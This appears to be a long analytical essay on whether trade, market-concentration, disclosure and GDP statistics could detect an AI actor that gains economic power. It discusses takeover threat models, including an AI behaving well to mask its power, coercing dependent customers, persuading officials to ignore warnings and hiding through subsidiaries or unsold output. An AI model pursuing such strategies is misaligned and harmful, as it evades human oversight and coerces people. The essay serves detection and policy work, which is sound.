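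Historians dispute how much Germany gained from this. *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl, 2001) examined archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 and concluded that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. After adjustments, the regional pattern of trade looked much as it had in 1913.

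Ritschl's findings weaken the claim that Germany deliberately created the dependence and profited greatly from it. The dependence may still have been harmful, because a country with one large customer is vulnerable whatever caused the dependence. Similarly, an AI actor might gain power over its customers simply because its competitors had failed.

Economists largely ignored Hirschman's book when it came out. According to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, the book received a single brief summary in a political science journal. It is now a founding text of geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade and finance to get their way.

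### A theory of economic coercion

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn Hirschman's idea into a formula. They define a country's power over a foreign company as what the company would lose if the country cut it off. Suppose a factory pays 5 for an AI service and earns a profit of 100, but would earn only 70 without the service. It should accept any demand that costs it less than 30, such as a higher price, a promise not to buy from a rival supplier, or a political favour. The supplier's power over the factory is therefore 30, even though its sales to the factory are only 5.

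The supplier can increase that power by improving its service or making the alternatives worse. Clayton and colleagues show that it may even subsidise its exports to make customers more dependent. An AI actor could therefore gain power by charging low prices, which tend to hold down its recorded output.

Their formula depends heavily on how much of the supply one country controls. Let w be the fraction of a country's imports of some product that a foreign power controls, and s the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers. This elasticity is above 1, because two suppliers of the same product can replace each other more easily than, say, workers can replace electricity. If the foreign power cuts off its supply, the effective price of the imports rises by a factor of:

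(1 ÷ (1 − w))^(1 ÷ (s − 1))

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for financial services, which gives the following results:

| Share controlled | Price of goods and other services multiplied by | Price of financial services multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 367 |

Going from 50% to 80% control of financial services roughly triples the factor by which the price would rise, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 19. The factor also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. Losing TSMC, which makes 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, would raise their effective price by about 60% if its chips were as easy to replace as ordinary goods, but 19-fold if they were as hard to replace as financial services.

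To estimate the total loss, the economists also include how much a country spends on the product, how much of it the country imports, and how well domestic suppliers could fill the gap. For each sector, the loss of profit in logarithms is:

4 × share of spending × log(1 − m + m × (1 − w)^((h − 1) ÷ (s − 1))) ÷ (1 − h)

Here m is the imported share of the sector's supply and h is the elasticity between domestic and foreign suppliers, which they set at half of s. The 4 comes from their assumption about how profits respond to costs. An invented country shows how a small sector can matter more than a large one:

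| | Financial services | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | 5% | 95% |
| Share imported | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those imports that a foreign power controls | 90% | 30% |
| Fall in profits if the foreign power cuts them off | 12.6% | 5.0% |

Finance accounts for 5% of spending but gives the foreign power more than twice as much leverage as the other 95%. If the country found another supplier and the foreign power's share of imported finance fell to 80%, the loss from being cut off would drop to 8.6%.

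Estimates from 2019 data have a similar pattern. Finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often control over 80 or 90% of the financial services that a country imports. Clayton and colleagues argue that this explains why those governments use financial sanctions so often, even though most countries spend little on finance.

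These percentages refer to profits, which are a fifth of national income in the model. The invented country's loss of 12.6% of profits would be about 2.5% of its income, far less than the 31% loss of output in the substitution example. One reason is that the main estimates set the elasticity between finance and everything else to 1, so they leave out the effect that made an input with an elasticity of 0.5 so damaging to lose. The main estimates are therefore probably too low for inputs a country cannot do without. A more general version of the formula can include this effect.

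### Would the threat work?

A company that loses a supplier can redesign its products, train staff or help a competing supplier expand. As it adapts, the elasticity of substitution rises. If the elasticity rose from 0.5 to 2 in the substitution example, the loss from a 90% cut would shrink from 31% to under 7%. A supplier therefore has the most power over its customers when they have little time to adapt. The coercion estimates assume that companies have already found the best substitutes they can, so they describe the medium run. A threat to switch off a hospital's AI immediately could be much more effective than those estimates imply.

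A supplier that carries out a threat also loses sales, and one that makes threats too often drives customers away. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant country can become more powerful by committing to limit its demands, because other countries then feel safe enough to rely on it. An AI actor seeking power might likewise treat its customers well for years, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence that it lacked power.

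Losing sales would matter less to an actor that made nearly everything it needed. If it had stockpiled the ore and the few components it still bought, it could go without sales for a while.

A demand can be valuable to whoever makes it even if the customer loses little by complying. The same three economists examine this in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026). A factory might lose almost nothing by publicly opposing a new regulation, but if a thousand factories did so, the regulation might fail. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country gives up some of this advantage when it threatens a government instead of companies, but it may get the government to put pressure on companies it could not easily threaten itself.

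Governments can also protect their economies in advance by subsidising domestic suppliers or restricting the use of foreign ones. Because power rises steeply near full control, even a little diversification can help a lot. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative provider with a 10% market share would let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure from the American-led group, without making it dependent on the new provider. But if every country protects itself separately, they may together give up too many of the benefits of trade.

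A government could also order a company on its own territory to keep supplying its customers, or take over its data centres. This is a strong objection to treating an AI company as equal in power to a state. The objection is weaker if the data centres are abroad, or if the government needs the company's models to run its own departments. In every case, officials would have to know that others depended on the company before the company exploited that dependence.

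### What the measure needs

Much of the data needed to measure economic power between countries already exists. Clayton and colleagues took trade in goods from the BACI database, trade in services from a joint OECD and World Trade Organization dataset, and domestic output from the OECD's input-output tables. Their main results use 2019 data, partly because many figures for later years were missing or likely to change.

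For an AI actor, the gaps are larger:

| What the measure needs | What exists | What is missing for an AI actor |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on each input | National and international input-output tables | Spending on AI services |
| The supplier's share | Trade data by country | Shares by owner, with all subsidiaries counted together |
| Domestic alternatives | Output by industry | Whether competitors have spare capacity |
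| Elasticities | Estimates for broad groups of goods and services | Estimates for particular AI models, chips and components |

Trade data attribute products to countries rather than owners. For example, chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia count as Taiwanese exports when they leave Taiwan, although either company could withhold them. Clayton and colleagues solve a similar problem by adding allied countries together, but doing the same for an AI actor would require knowing which companies it controlled.

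Broad categories can also hide the most important dependencies. The coercion estimates treat all goods and non-financial services as one sector, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this could mask Chinese control of rare earths and other minerals used to make semiconductors. The estimates also do not trace inputs through third countries. If Vietnam uses Chinese parts in goods it sells to the United States, the estimates do not count those parts as American dependence on China.

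The elasticities are the hardest part to estimate. Clayton and colleagues call the elasticity for trade notoriously difficult to estimate, even though economists have decades of data on how buyers respond to changes in prices and tariffs. Their elasticity for financial services, 1.78, is a weighted average of 1.6 for banking and similar services and 2.2 for insurance, both from a single earlier paper. AI models may be on sale for less than a year before a new version replaces them, and if an AI actor has never withdrawn a service, there is no comparable record of how buyers respond to losing it.

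Even with better surveys, the formula would rely on prices. If the factory got its AI service free, its profit would be 105, and the supplier could reduce that by 35 by switching the service off. But the factory's recorded spending on the service would be zero, so the supplier's power over it would also be zero in a measure based on spending shares.

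## Do measures of market concentration identify the actor?

Measures of market concentration can show that one actor dominates a market as long as that actor sells to others, but official measures do not name it, and an actor that stops selling no longer appears in them. When one or two firms account for most of an industry, statistical offices usually withhold the industry's figures under confidentiality rules, so that nobody can work out what those firms reported.

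### Five firms, then four

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is derived from Hirschman's index of trade dependence. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the index noticeably and leaves it above 1,800. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

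Suppose five companies make robots and each has 20% of sales. The index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Company A then stops selling robots and keeps all the ones it makes for its own factories. Its share falls to zero, however many it makes. If the other four sell as many as before, each now has 25%, and the index rises to 4 × 25² = 2,500.

That rise would at least be a sign that something had changed, but it would draw attention to the four companies still selling. If A had been dominant, the index would have fallen.

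| | A's share | Share of each other company | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal companies | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |
| A is dominant | 60% | 10% | 4,000 |
| A stops selling, in either case | 0% | 25% | 2,500 |

When the dominant company withdraws, the market appears to have become more competitive.

According to the Census Bureau, the official American index uses sales, value of shipments or revenue, depending on the industry. A might still partly show up in manufacturing, because American surveys have asked manufacturers to count goods they transfer to their other plants as shipments, at full commercial value. But A would estimate that value itself, and a data centre that does computing for its owner ships no goods. Google has long designed AI chips for its own data centres, and market shares based on chip sales leave those chips out.

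### One group, many markets

Measuring concentration also requires deciding which sales belong to the same market. The Department of Commerce notes that American statisticians collect much of their data by establishment, or site. They give each site an industry code, so a group with a power station, a chip plant, a data centre and a robot factory appears in four industries.

Suppose each of those industries has sales of 1,000. In each one, the group has 15% of sales and 17 unrelated companies have 5% apiece. The index for every industry is 15² + 17 × 5² = 650, far below 1,800. Yet the group sells 600 in total, twelve times as much as any other company. Pooling the four industries would make the group even harder to detect. It would still have 15% of sales, but the index would fall to 331 because the other 68 companies would have only 1.25% each.

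The choice of market boundaries can change whether measured concentration rises or falls. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites research showing that American markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. Another study it cites found that the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrowly defined product markets.

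National borders create a similar problem. The Census Bureau's concentration tables for 2022, announced in *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025), cover only the United States, so they would leave out an American company's factories in Mexico.

Company accounts do include foreign branches, and many economists calculate concentration from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. ITIF (2024), an American technology think tank, objects that Compustat measures worldwide sales instead of domestic ones and probably puts some firms in the wrong industries. Worldwide sales would be an advantage for finding an AI actor. ITIF also objects that the database leaves out private companies, even Cargill, the 14th largest company in the United States, and this matters more here. The Federal Reserve (2023) tested a partial remedy, dividing the largest listed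 firms' sales by the whole industry's sales from the national accounts. This works only if the largest firms are listed, and an actor that wanted privacy could stay unlisted.

### Firms that are separate only on paper

If three of the five robot makers had the same owner, the index should be 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400 instead of 2,000. Anyone who counted them separately would miss the dominant firm. A majority stake is fairly easy to account for, because the companies then belong to one group. Minority stakes and exclusive contracts are harder, and they are common in AI.

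*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes relationships among about 9,700 organisations, which a language model extracted from over 13,000 public documents. The documents linked Microsoft and OpenAI through investment in each of 48 months. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which had also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepared training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Dutch machine maker ASML bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral and received an advisory seat on its strategic committee. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which had itself bought the social network X and received $2 billion from Tesla.

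An ordinary index would count Microsoft and OpenAI as two firms, but counting them as one would also be wrong. Cen and colleagues quote an April 2026 report that the partnership was visibly fraying. A stake or contract shows that one company may be able to influence another, but not how much.

Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI from the network, using each company's share of reported relationships instead of its share of sales. On the usual scale, it was 540 for computing and hardware and 360 for AI models. They conclude that concentration is rising over time, but they also report a rise in the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, which suggests otherwise.

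Counting relationships favours companies that journalists write about. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had the most ties, while ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, was not in the top 15. When Cen and colleagues ranked companies by how far upstream they are, TSMC came first. The map also leaves out private deals, and about 80% of the relationships appeared in only one document in a given month. Researchers can use it to find leads on who may be acting together, but not to measure reliably how much anyone controls.

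Even a complete register of stakes and contracts between robot makers might not show that they all let the same AI system set their output. Similarly, a register of owners would not show which pension funds share an AI agent.

### The AI supply chain on one index

*Artificial Intelligence* calculates an HHI for successive stages of AI production as of July 2026. Its sources range from official mineral statistics to market researchers' estimates, and it labels each figure by how directly it was measured. The stages include high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two.

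| Stage | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19%, one company | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79%, China | 6,241 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 |
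| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |

Concentration is lowest for AI models, which receive most of the public attention, and much higher for the physical inputs. According to the study, competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated stages, because those stages are abroad or controlled by foreign states.

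The high figures are convincing, since no reasonable choice of data would make ASML's market look competitive. The low figure for AI models is much weaker, because it comes from a single day's shares of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access that doesn't include customers who buy directly from a developer. Among AI start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI together receive about 89% of revenue. Even if they split that equally, the index would be at least 3,960. That figure is probably too high for the whole market, since it leaves out large companies such as Google, but the same stage can look competitive or highly concentrated depending on whose sales one counts. Shares of computing capacity might produce a third result.

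The result also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. The index is only about 500 when calculated from the number of leading models each developer released. When developers are grouped by nationality, it was 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The higher figure is relevant if the actor is a state that can direct its companies.

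Sources often combine small producers under "others", and the study leaves that group out when it squares the shares. This assumes the group consists of many tiny firms, so the index is a minimum. If two companies have 40% and 20% and "others" have 40%, the index is 2,000. If a single owner secretly controlled all the others, the true figure would be 3,600. An AI actor that worked through dozens of small companies would be in the group the method leaves out.

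### While the actor still sells

Despite these problems, concentration measures are among the best public evidence about an actor that still has customers. The HHI is most informative when a supplier is close to full control of a market, which is also where its leverage rises steeply. An HHI of 8,100 means that the largest firm has between 89% and 90% of the market, while an HHI of 1,150 is consistent with a share anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

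Private market researchers can also name companies, which official tables cannot. The table above names TSMC and ASML because its figures for them do not come from confidential surveys. A high score can identify an actor that is willing to use its position. In the case of gallium, that actor is China, which required export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

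Competition authorities can also use the index to decide when to investigate further. If two of the five equal robot makers merged, the index would rise from 2,000 to 2,800, and officials would know which companies were responsible. Wohlleben (2025) reports in *The Structural Presumption* that the current administration has kept the 2023 guidelines. Wohlleben also finds that a rule based only on the change in the index may be better at detecting mergers that let a company raise its prices.

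Merger review does not catch an actor that grows by building new factories instead of buying competitors. The concentration index also does not rise when a company buys its supplier, because the two were not competitors. Even a high market share does not prove power. *Artificial Intelligence* notes that a dominant firm may be unable to raise its prices if competitors can easily enter the market or if its customers are powerful.

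### Why figures disappear as a firm grows

Statistical offices promise companies that nobody will be able to identify their answers in published tables. The main risk comes from competitors, who can subtract their own figures from a total.

Wang (2015), in *eConfidentiality*, explains the p-percent rule, which the Census Bureau uses to decide whether to withhold a total. Suppose an industry in one county has sales of 375, of which the largest company sells 250, the second largest 100 and everyone else 25. If the Bureau published the total, the second company could subtract its own 100 and conclude that the largest sold at most 275, which is 25, or 10%, above the true figure. The rule requires this margin to be at least p% of the largest company's sales. If p were 20, the margin would have to be at least 50, so the Bureau would withhold the total. The Bureau keeps the real value of p secret.

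Many statistical offices use a dominance rule, which withholds a figure when the largest few companies account for more than a set share of it. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* describes a common version that sets the limit at 80% for the top two. In its example, two companies earn 50,000 and 41,000 out of 100,000, or 91% together, so the office does not publish the total.

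Both rules hide more as one company becomes more dominant. In this invented industry, total sales stay at 100 while company A grows.

| | Early | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Second-largest company | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Margin the p-percent rule requires (p = 20) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Share of the top two | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Does the office publish the total? | Yes | Yes | No |

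Withholding one figure is rarely enough. In Wang's example, the same industry has sales of 700 and 400 in two other counties and a three-county total of 1,475, so anyone could recover the missing 375 by subtraction. The office has to withhold other figures too, including some from industries where no firm dominates.

A gap in the table is a clue to concentration. The Census Bureau's *Economic Census Data Dictionary* explains that the letter D marks figures withheld to protect individual companies. The bureau may give a range instead, but the highest range is "$5 billion or more", which would cover sales of both $6 billion and $600 billion. Gaps are also common, with Wang counting about a million in each of 18 sectors, excluding those that protect other figures. A gap in the national total for a large industry would be more revealing than one for bakeries in a small county, but it would not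 show whether the dominant company was an AI actor.

For some tables, American statistical offices could once add small random changes, called noise, to companies' data and publish figures that they would otherwise have withheld. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned this method at the Census Bureau and the BEA. Both agencies must now favor publishing less detail, for instance by combining industries, and withhold figures only as a last resort.

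The order's stated aim is accuracy. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban will not affect most of the bureau's economic indicators, because they already relied on withholding figures. It will affect the Quarterly Financial Report, and the bureau is looking for a new way to protect its county-level data on businesses. APDU, an association of data users, objects in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that the public will get less detail without any guarantee of greater accuracy.

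The ban probably makes an AI actor harder to detect. A company with 80% of the robot industry would still stand out if a statistical office changed every company's sales by up to 5% at random, but it might not if the office combined robots with all other machinery.

### What the offices know

Ireland's CSO knew which companies had caused the 26% jump in GDP in 2015. According to a July answer to the Oireachtas (2016), the Irish parliament, the CSO's Large Cases Unit works with a core group of the largest multinationals to check that their data reflect how they are organised and what they do in Ireland. Companies had reported their relocations to this unit, according to a later answer to the Oireachtas (2016). Eurostat officials visited in August and verified the results.

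The CSO did not publicly name the companies. The Irish Times' *Crazy growth figures bear scant relationship to reality* explained that the office could not give details that would identify them, and eolas Magazine reported criticism of a total lack of transparency. The CSO was following Irish law, which lets it release information only for statistical purposes and in a form that nobody can relate, even indirectly, to an identifiable business.

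The US Census Bureau also knows more about dominant companies than it publishes. It protects the confidentiality of whole companies as well as individual sites, so for every figure in its tables it has to add up what each company's sites contributed. It already identifies the companies that dominate each industry and place to decide which figures to withhold. It could presumably use the same calculation to list the companies that dominate many industries at once.

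Statistical offices use group registers to record who controls each subsidiary of a multinational. Eurostat runs one for multinationals active in Europe, and national offices can use it only for statistics. The OECD and the UN have compiled a public register for 500 of the world's largest multinationals. It relies on public sources, so it would probably miss subsidiaries that an actor had hidden.

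Officials can share some of this information with each other. The Department of Commerce's order does not restrict data that the Census Bureau, the BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lawfully exchange. A separate confidentiality law covers the tax records that the Census Bureau uses to build part of its business register. Competition authorities and security agencies generally cannot see companies' survey answers.

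Statistical offices keep companies' survey answers from regulators because companies answer more honestly when they know that regulators will not see them. An AI actor, too, would have more reason to lie if statisticians passed its returns to the authorities. But the rule also means that an office could notice one company's growing dominance and be unable to tell anyone which company it was. A competition authority would have to demand the same facts from the company itself, and would first need some other reason to suspect the company.

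## Would the figures move in time?

If an AI actor's factories and equipment doubled every year, GDP could show the growth years before the actor outgrew everyone else, but if they doubled every month, most official statistics would be published too late. An actor might also take control without growing much first, and AI risk researchers have long disagreed about whether GDP would give any warning of that.

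### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would transform the economy gradually. In testable terms, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

Christiano's main argument was that a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one and usually has almost as much impact. So before anyone builds AI that can make the economy grow by 100% a year, someone should have built AI that makes it grow by 50% a year, probably years earlier. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a major exception. He also considered growth a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage, so if he is right, GDP should give some warning.

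Even a transition that passes Christiano's test could seem sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, supposes that AI can do any work people do and that AI output triples every year. Here human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
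| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and would fully double if human output grew a little. But growth in year 2 looks ordinary. Someone who saw the 7.1% figure at the start of year 4 would have two years before the year in which output doubles.

### Control before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that AI could bring about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, before it speeds up growth. AI would cause both, but it might do so through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays would be similar.

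Kokotajlo gives several reasons why control might come before faster economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one very capable adviser. Growth also requires new products and factories, which take years to develop and build, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not have to seize power if it could persuade officials to ignore the people warning about it. Growth could also stay low because rival superpowers kept their best AI research to themselves instead of selling the technology. That last case is the closest to an AI actor that keeps most of what it makes.

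One objection is that there are many more ways to make money with AI than to take control with it, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do that many could probably also do whatever taking control requires. The 30% is only an illustration, so his reply shows only that the order is uncertain. He also says that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up.

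Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano disagreed, arguing that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy them and raise growth before much better versions existed. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, cited research suggesting the opposite. Economists have found that steam engines, electric motors and computers required costly reorganisation, which may have reduced output at first.

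So far the American economy fits Barnett's point better. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The data-centre boom has barely raised GDP either, partly because of imports. Furman points out that when the economy is already near full employment, the central bank also raises interest rates to contain the extra demand, which discourages other investment, such as housing. An AI actor's building programme could likewise displace other activity and leave total GDP almost unchanged.

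This is good evidence that AI's abilities can advance well ahead of its effect on growth, but not that AI will be able to take control early.

### Was growth already unusual in 1700?

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850. In his view, by then it had long been too late for other peoples to easily prevent European dominance.

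The best reply is in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* at the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter argued that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700, using population as a rough guide to output:

| Annual population growth | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
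| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

These rates are tiny by modern standards, but even 0.14% a year was unusual. Had the world's population grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased more than 4,000-fold, whereas typical estimates put the increase closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world GDP, and that the example supported his case less than he had thought. He still maintained that an observer could not have been sure of a change until about 1700, and that by then it was already too late. The commenter suggested a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and observers agree only at the end of the seven years that something fundamental has changed.

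The commenter's figures show an early acceleration, but nobody was publishing GDP in 1700, and historians reconstructed the figures much later. The exchange also suggests watching the fastest-growing part of the economy instead of the total. For an AI actor, that means watching a single company or group.

### One company against the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson mainly asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output. If growth keeps accelerating as economies get larger, the largest economy pulls further ahead. The other countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to be sure of staying ahead. An appendix applies the same threshold to a company.

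The company gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That gives it nearly all the world's capacity for mental work, after adjusting for quality. But it also needs factories, machines and power stations, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. The company could not buy that much even if it spent $1 trillion a year.

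It would have to make capital that builds more capital. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires the first $1 trillion and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would then own more physical capital than everyone else combined, assuming it finds enough land, ore and energy and everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.

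Davidson considers this outcome plausible but unlikely. He expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI matches people at most tasks. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company might first use AI to improve its AI software very rapidly.

If its capital doubled every year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would take about 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, or just over nine if everyone else's capital grew by 3% a year, and the monopoly would have to last that long.

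Rivals would have years to copy the technology. A buyer can take a robot apart to see how it works, and developers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use. Davidson thinks this copying could stop a country from outgrowing the rest of the world, because its companies would compete to sell abroad. He considers it a smaller obstacle for a single company, which can refuse any sale that would help its rivals catch up. Governments could also intervene, and would have strong reasons to, since a company with that much industry could produce weapons. But they would have to know in time what the company was building.

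### What would come out when

Suppose the company reaches $1 trillion of capital on 1 January 2027, all of it in the United States. Its capital would overtake the rest of the world's around 20 September 2027 if it doubled every month, or in August 2035 if it doubled every year. The table uses publication dates from BEA's *Release Schedule* where they exist and otherwise assumes the usual delays.

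| Series | Publication date | Company's capital, doubling monthly | Company's capital, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GDP estimate for January to March 2027 | late April 2027 | $15 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Industry tables for the same quarter | 25 June 2027 | $56 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| First GDP estimate for April to June 2027 | 29 July 2027 | $120 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
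| First annual revision covering all of 2027 | September 2028 | over $400 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Survey of American multinationals for 2027 | November 2029 | over $400 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| Concentration tables from the 2027 business census | about 2030 | over $400 trillion | $8–16 trillion |

Detailed official statistics on companies typically come out more than a year after the period they cover. According to BEA's *Release Schedule* (2026), data on American multinationals' activities in 2024 came out on 20 November 2026. The equivalent data on foreign multinationals' American subsidiaries came out in July 2026. The Census Bureau surveys all industries in detail only every five years, and it announced its concentration tables for 2022 in 2025. If a company began to grow just after one census, the next might not reveal it for seven or eight years.

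With monthly doubling, the first GDP estimate could in principle be enough to reveal the company's growth. The company would add $7 trillion of capital in the first quarter, while the whole American economy produces about $7.5 trillion in a quarter. If statisticians recorded the new capital at full value, GDP would almost double, and the estimate would be published nearly five months before the company overtook everyone else.

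They might well not record it that soon. Early estimates rely heavily on sales, and the company would be keeping its robots rather than selling them. BEA (2026) says it adds the Census Bureau's annual business survey and tax-return statistics during the annual revision each autumn, when it typically reopens the past five years of figures. By the time a revision covered all of 2027, the company would have been ahead for a year.

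Any interruption in publication would also matter more at this speed. Because of the 2025 government shutdown, BEA cancelled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP and moved the initial figure to 23 December, about eight weeks later than usual (*Economic Release Schedule Updates*, 2025). Capital that doubles monthly would more than triple during that delay.

### Annual doubling in the GDP figures

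With annual doubling, the delays matter much less. The following table assumes that the company produces only equipment for its own use, that it added $0.5 trillion of capital in 2026, and that the rest of the American economy stays at $30 trillion.

| Year | Company's capital at the end of the year | As a share of everyone else's | Growth it adds to American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $2 trillion | 0.5% | 1.6% |
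| 2028 | $4 trillion | 1% | 3.2% |
| 2029 | $8 trillion | 2% | 6.3% |
| 2030 | $16 trillion | 4% | 11.8% |

The extra growth in 2027 would be easy to miss. Annualised American growth was 0.5% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The BEA first estimated the third-quarter figure at 3.4%, then revised it less than four weeks later. That revision amounted to about $17 billion of output in the quarter, so if a company added less than that, its contribution could be smaller than an ordinary revision and go unnoticed.

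The extra growth would be unmistakable by 2029. The full-year figures would come out more than five years before the company overtook everyone else, and even the slow survey of multinationals would be published in time.

Recording only part of the company's output would delay this warning but not necessarily prevent it. Each time the recorded amount halves, the signal comes later by about the time the company's output takes to double. If the company spread its factories evenly over a world economy four times the size of America's, growth would take two more years to look equally unusual. Recording the equipment at a tenth of its value would add another 3.3 years. Together, these delays would move the signal from 2029 to about 2034, only about a year before the company pulled ahead. Where robots build robots and statisticians value them at cost, the recorded fraction could keep shrinking,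 and the signal might never appear.

The fastest series are the least able to identify the actor. Monthly trade figures come out about five weeks after the month ends, and GDP about four weeks after the quarter ends, but both are totals that don't show individual companies. County GDP might help more, because a giant robot factory would stand out in a rural county's figures, as multinationals did in Ireland's in 2015. But county figures for 2025 came out in December 2026, which would be soon enough only if the company were doubling no faster than once a year.

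### If growth is slower

Most economists don't expect anything close to this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 ordinary Americans. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but expected the American economy to grow only 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts from governments and private forecasters were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

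More recently, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agreed that AI's abilities are already exploding but called annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% more reasonable, which would roughly double income in 15 years. Many people at AI companies disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year, and one of the company's researchers advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

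Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth would require several things to happen together, including fast automation across the whole economy and enough buyers for the output. This is a strong reason to doubt that total GDP will explode, but a weaker reason to doubt that one self-sufficient actor could grow quickly. Such an actor would only have to automate its own factories, and it would use its own output.

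If the actor grew slowly too, there would be far more time to detect it. An actor that started with $1 trillion and grew by 20% a year would take about 39 years to overtake everyone else's capital, if theirs grew by 3%. Even the five-yearly census would come out several times before then. But slow growth would give no extra warning of an actor that gained power in the ways Kokotajlo describes, because a government could come to depend on one company's AI during a year in which GDP grew by 2.5%.

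## What else could be monitored?

The most useful addition to standard statistics would be a count of AI computing capacity by owner, because it would cover individual companies and include chips whose output nobody buys. Governments could combine it with records of how companies use AI models internally and registers of who controls land, power stations and firms. An actor could distort any one of these sources, but distorting them all consistently would be much harder.

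### Computing capacity by owner

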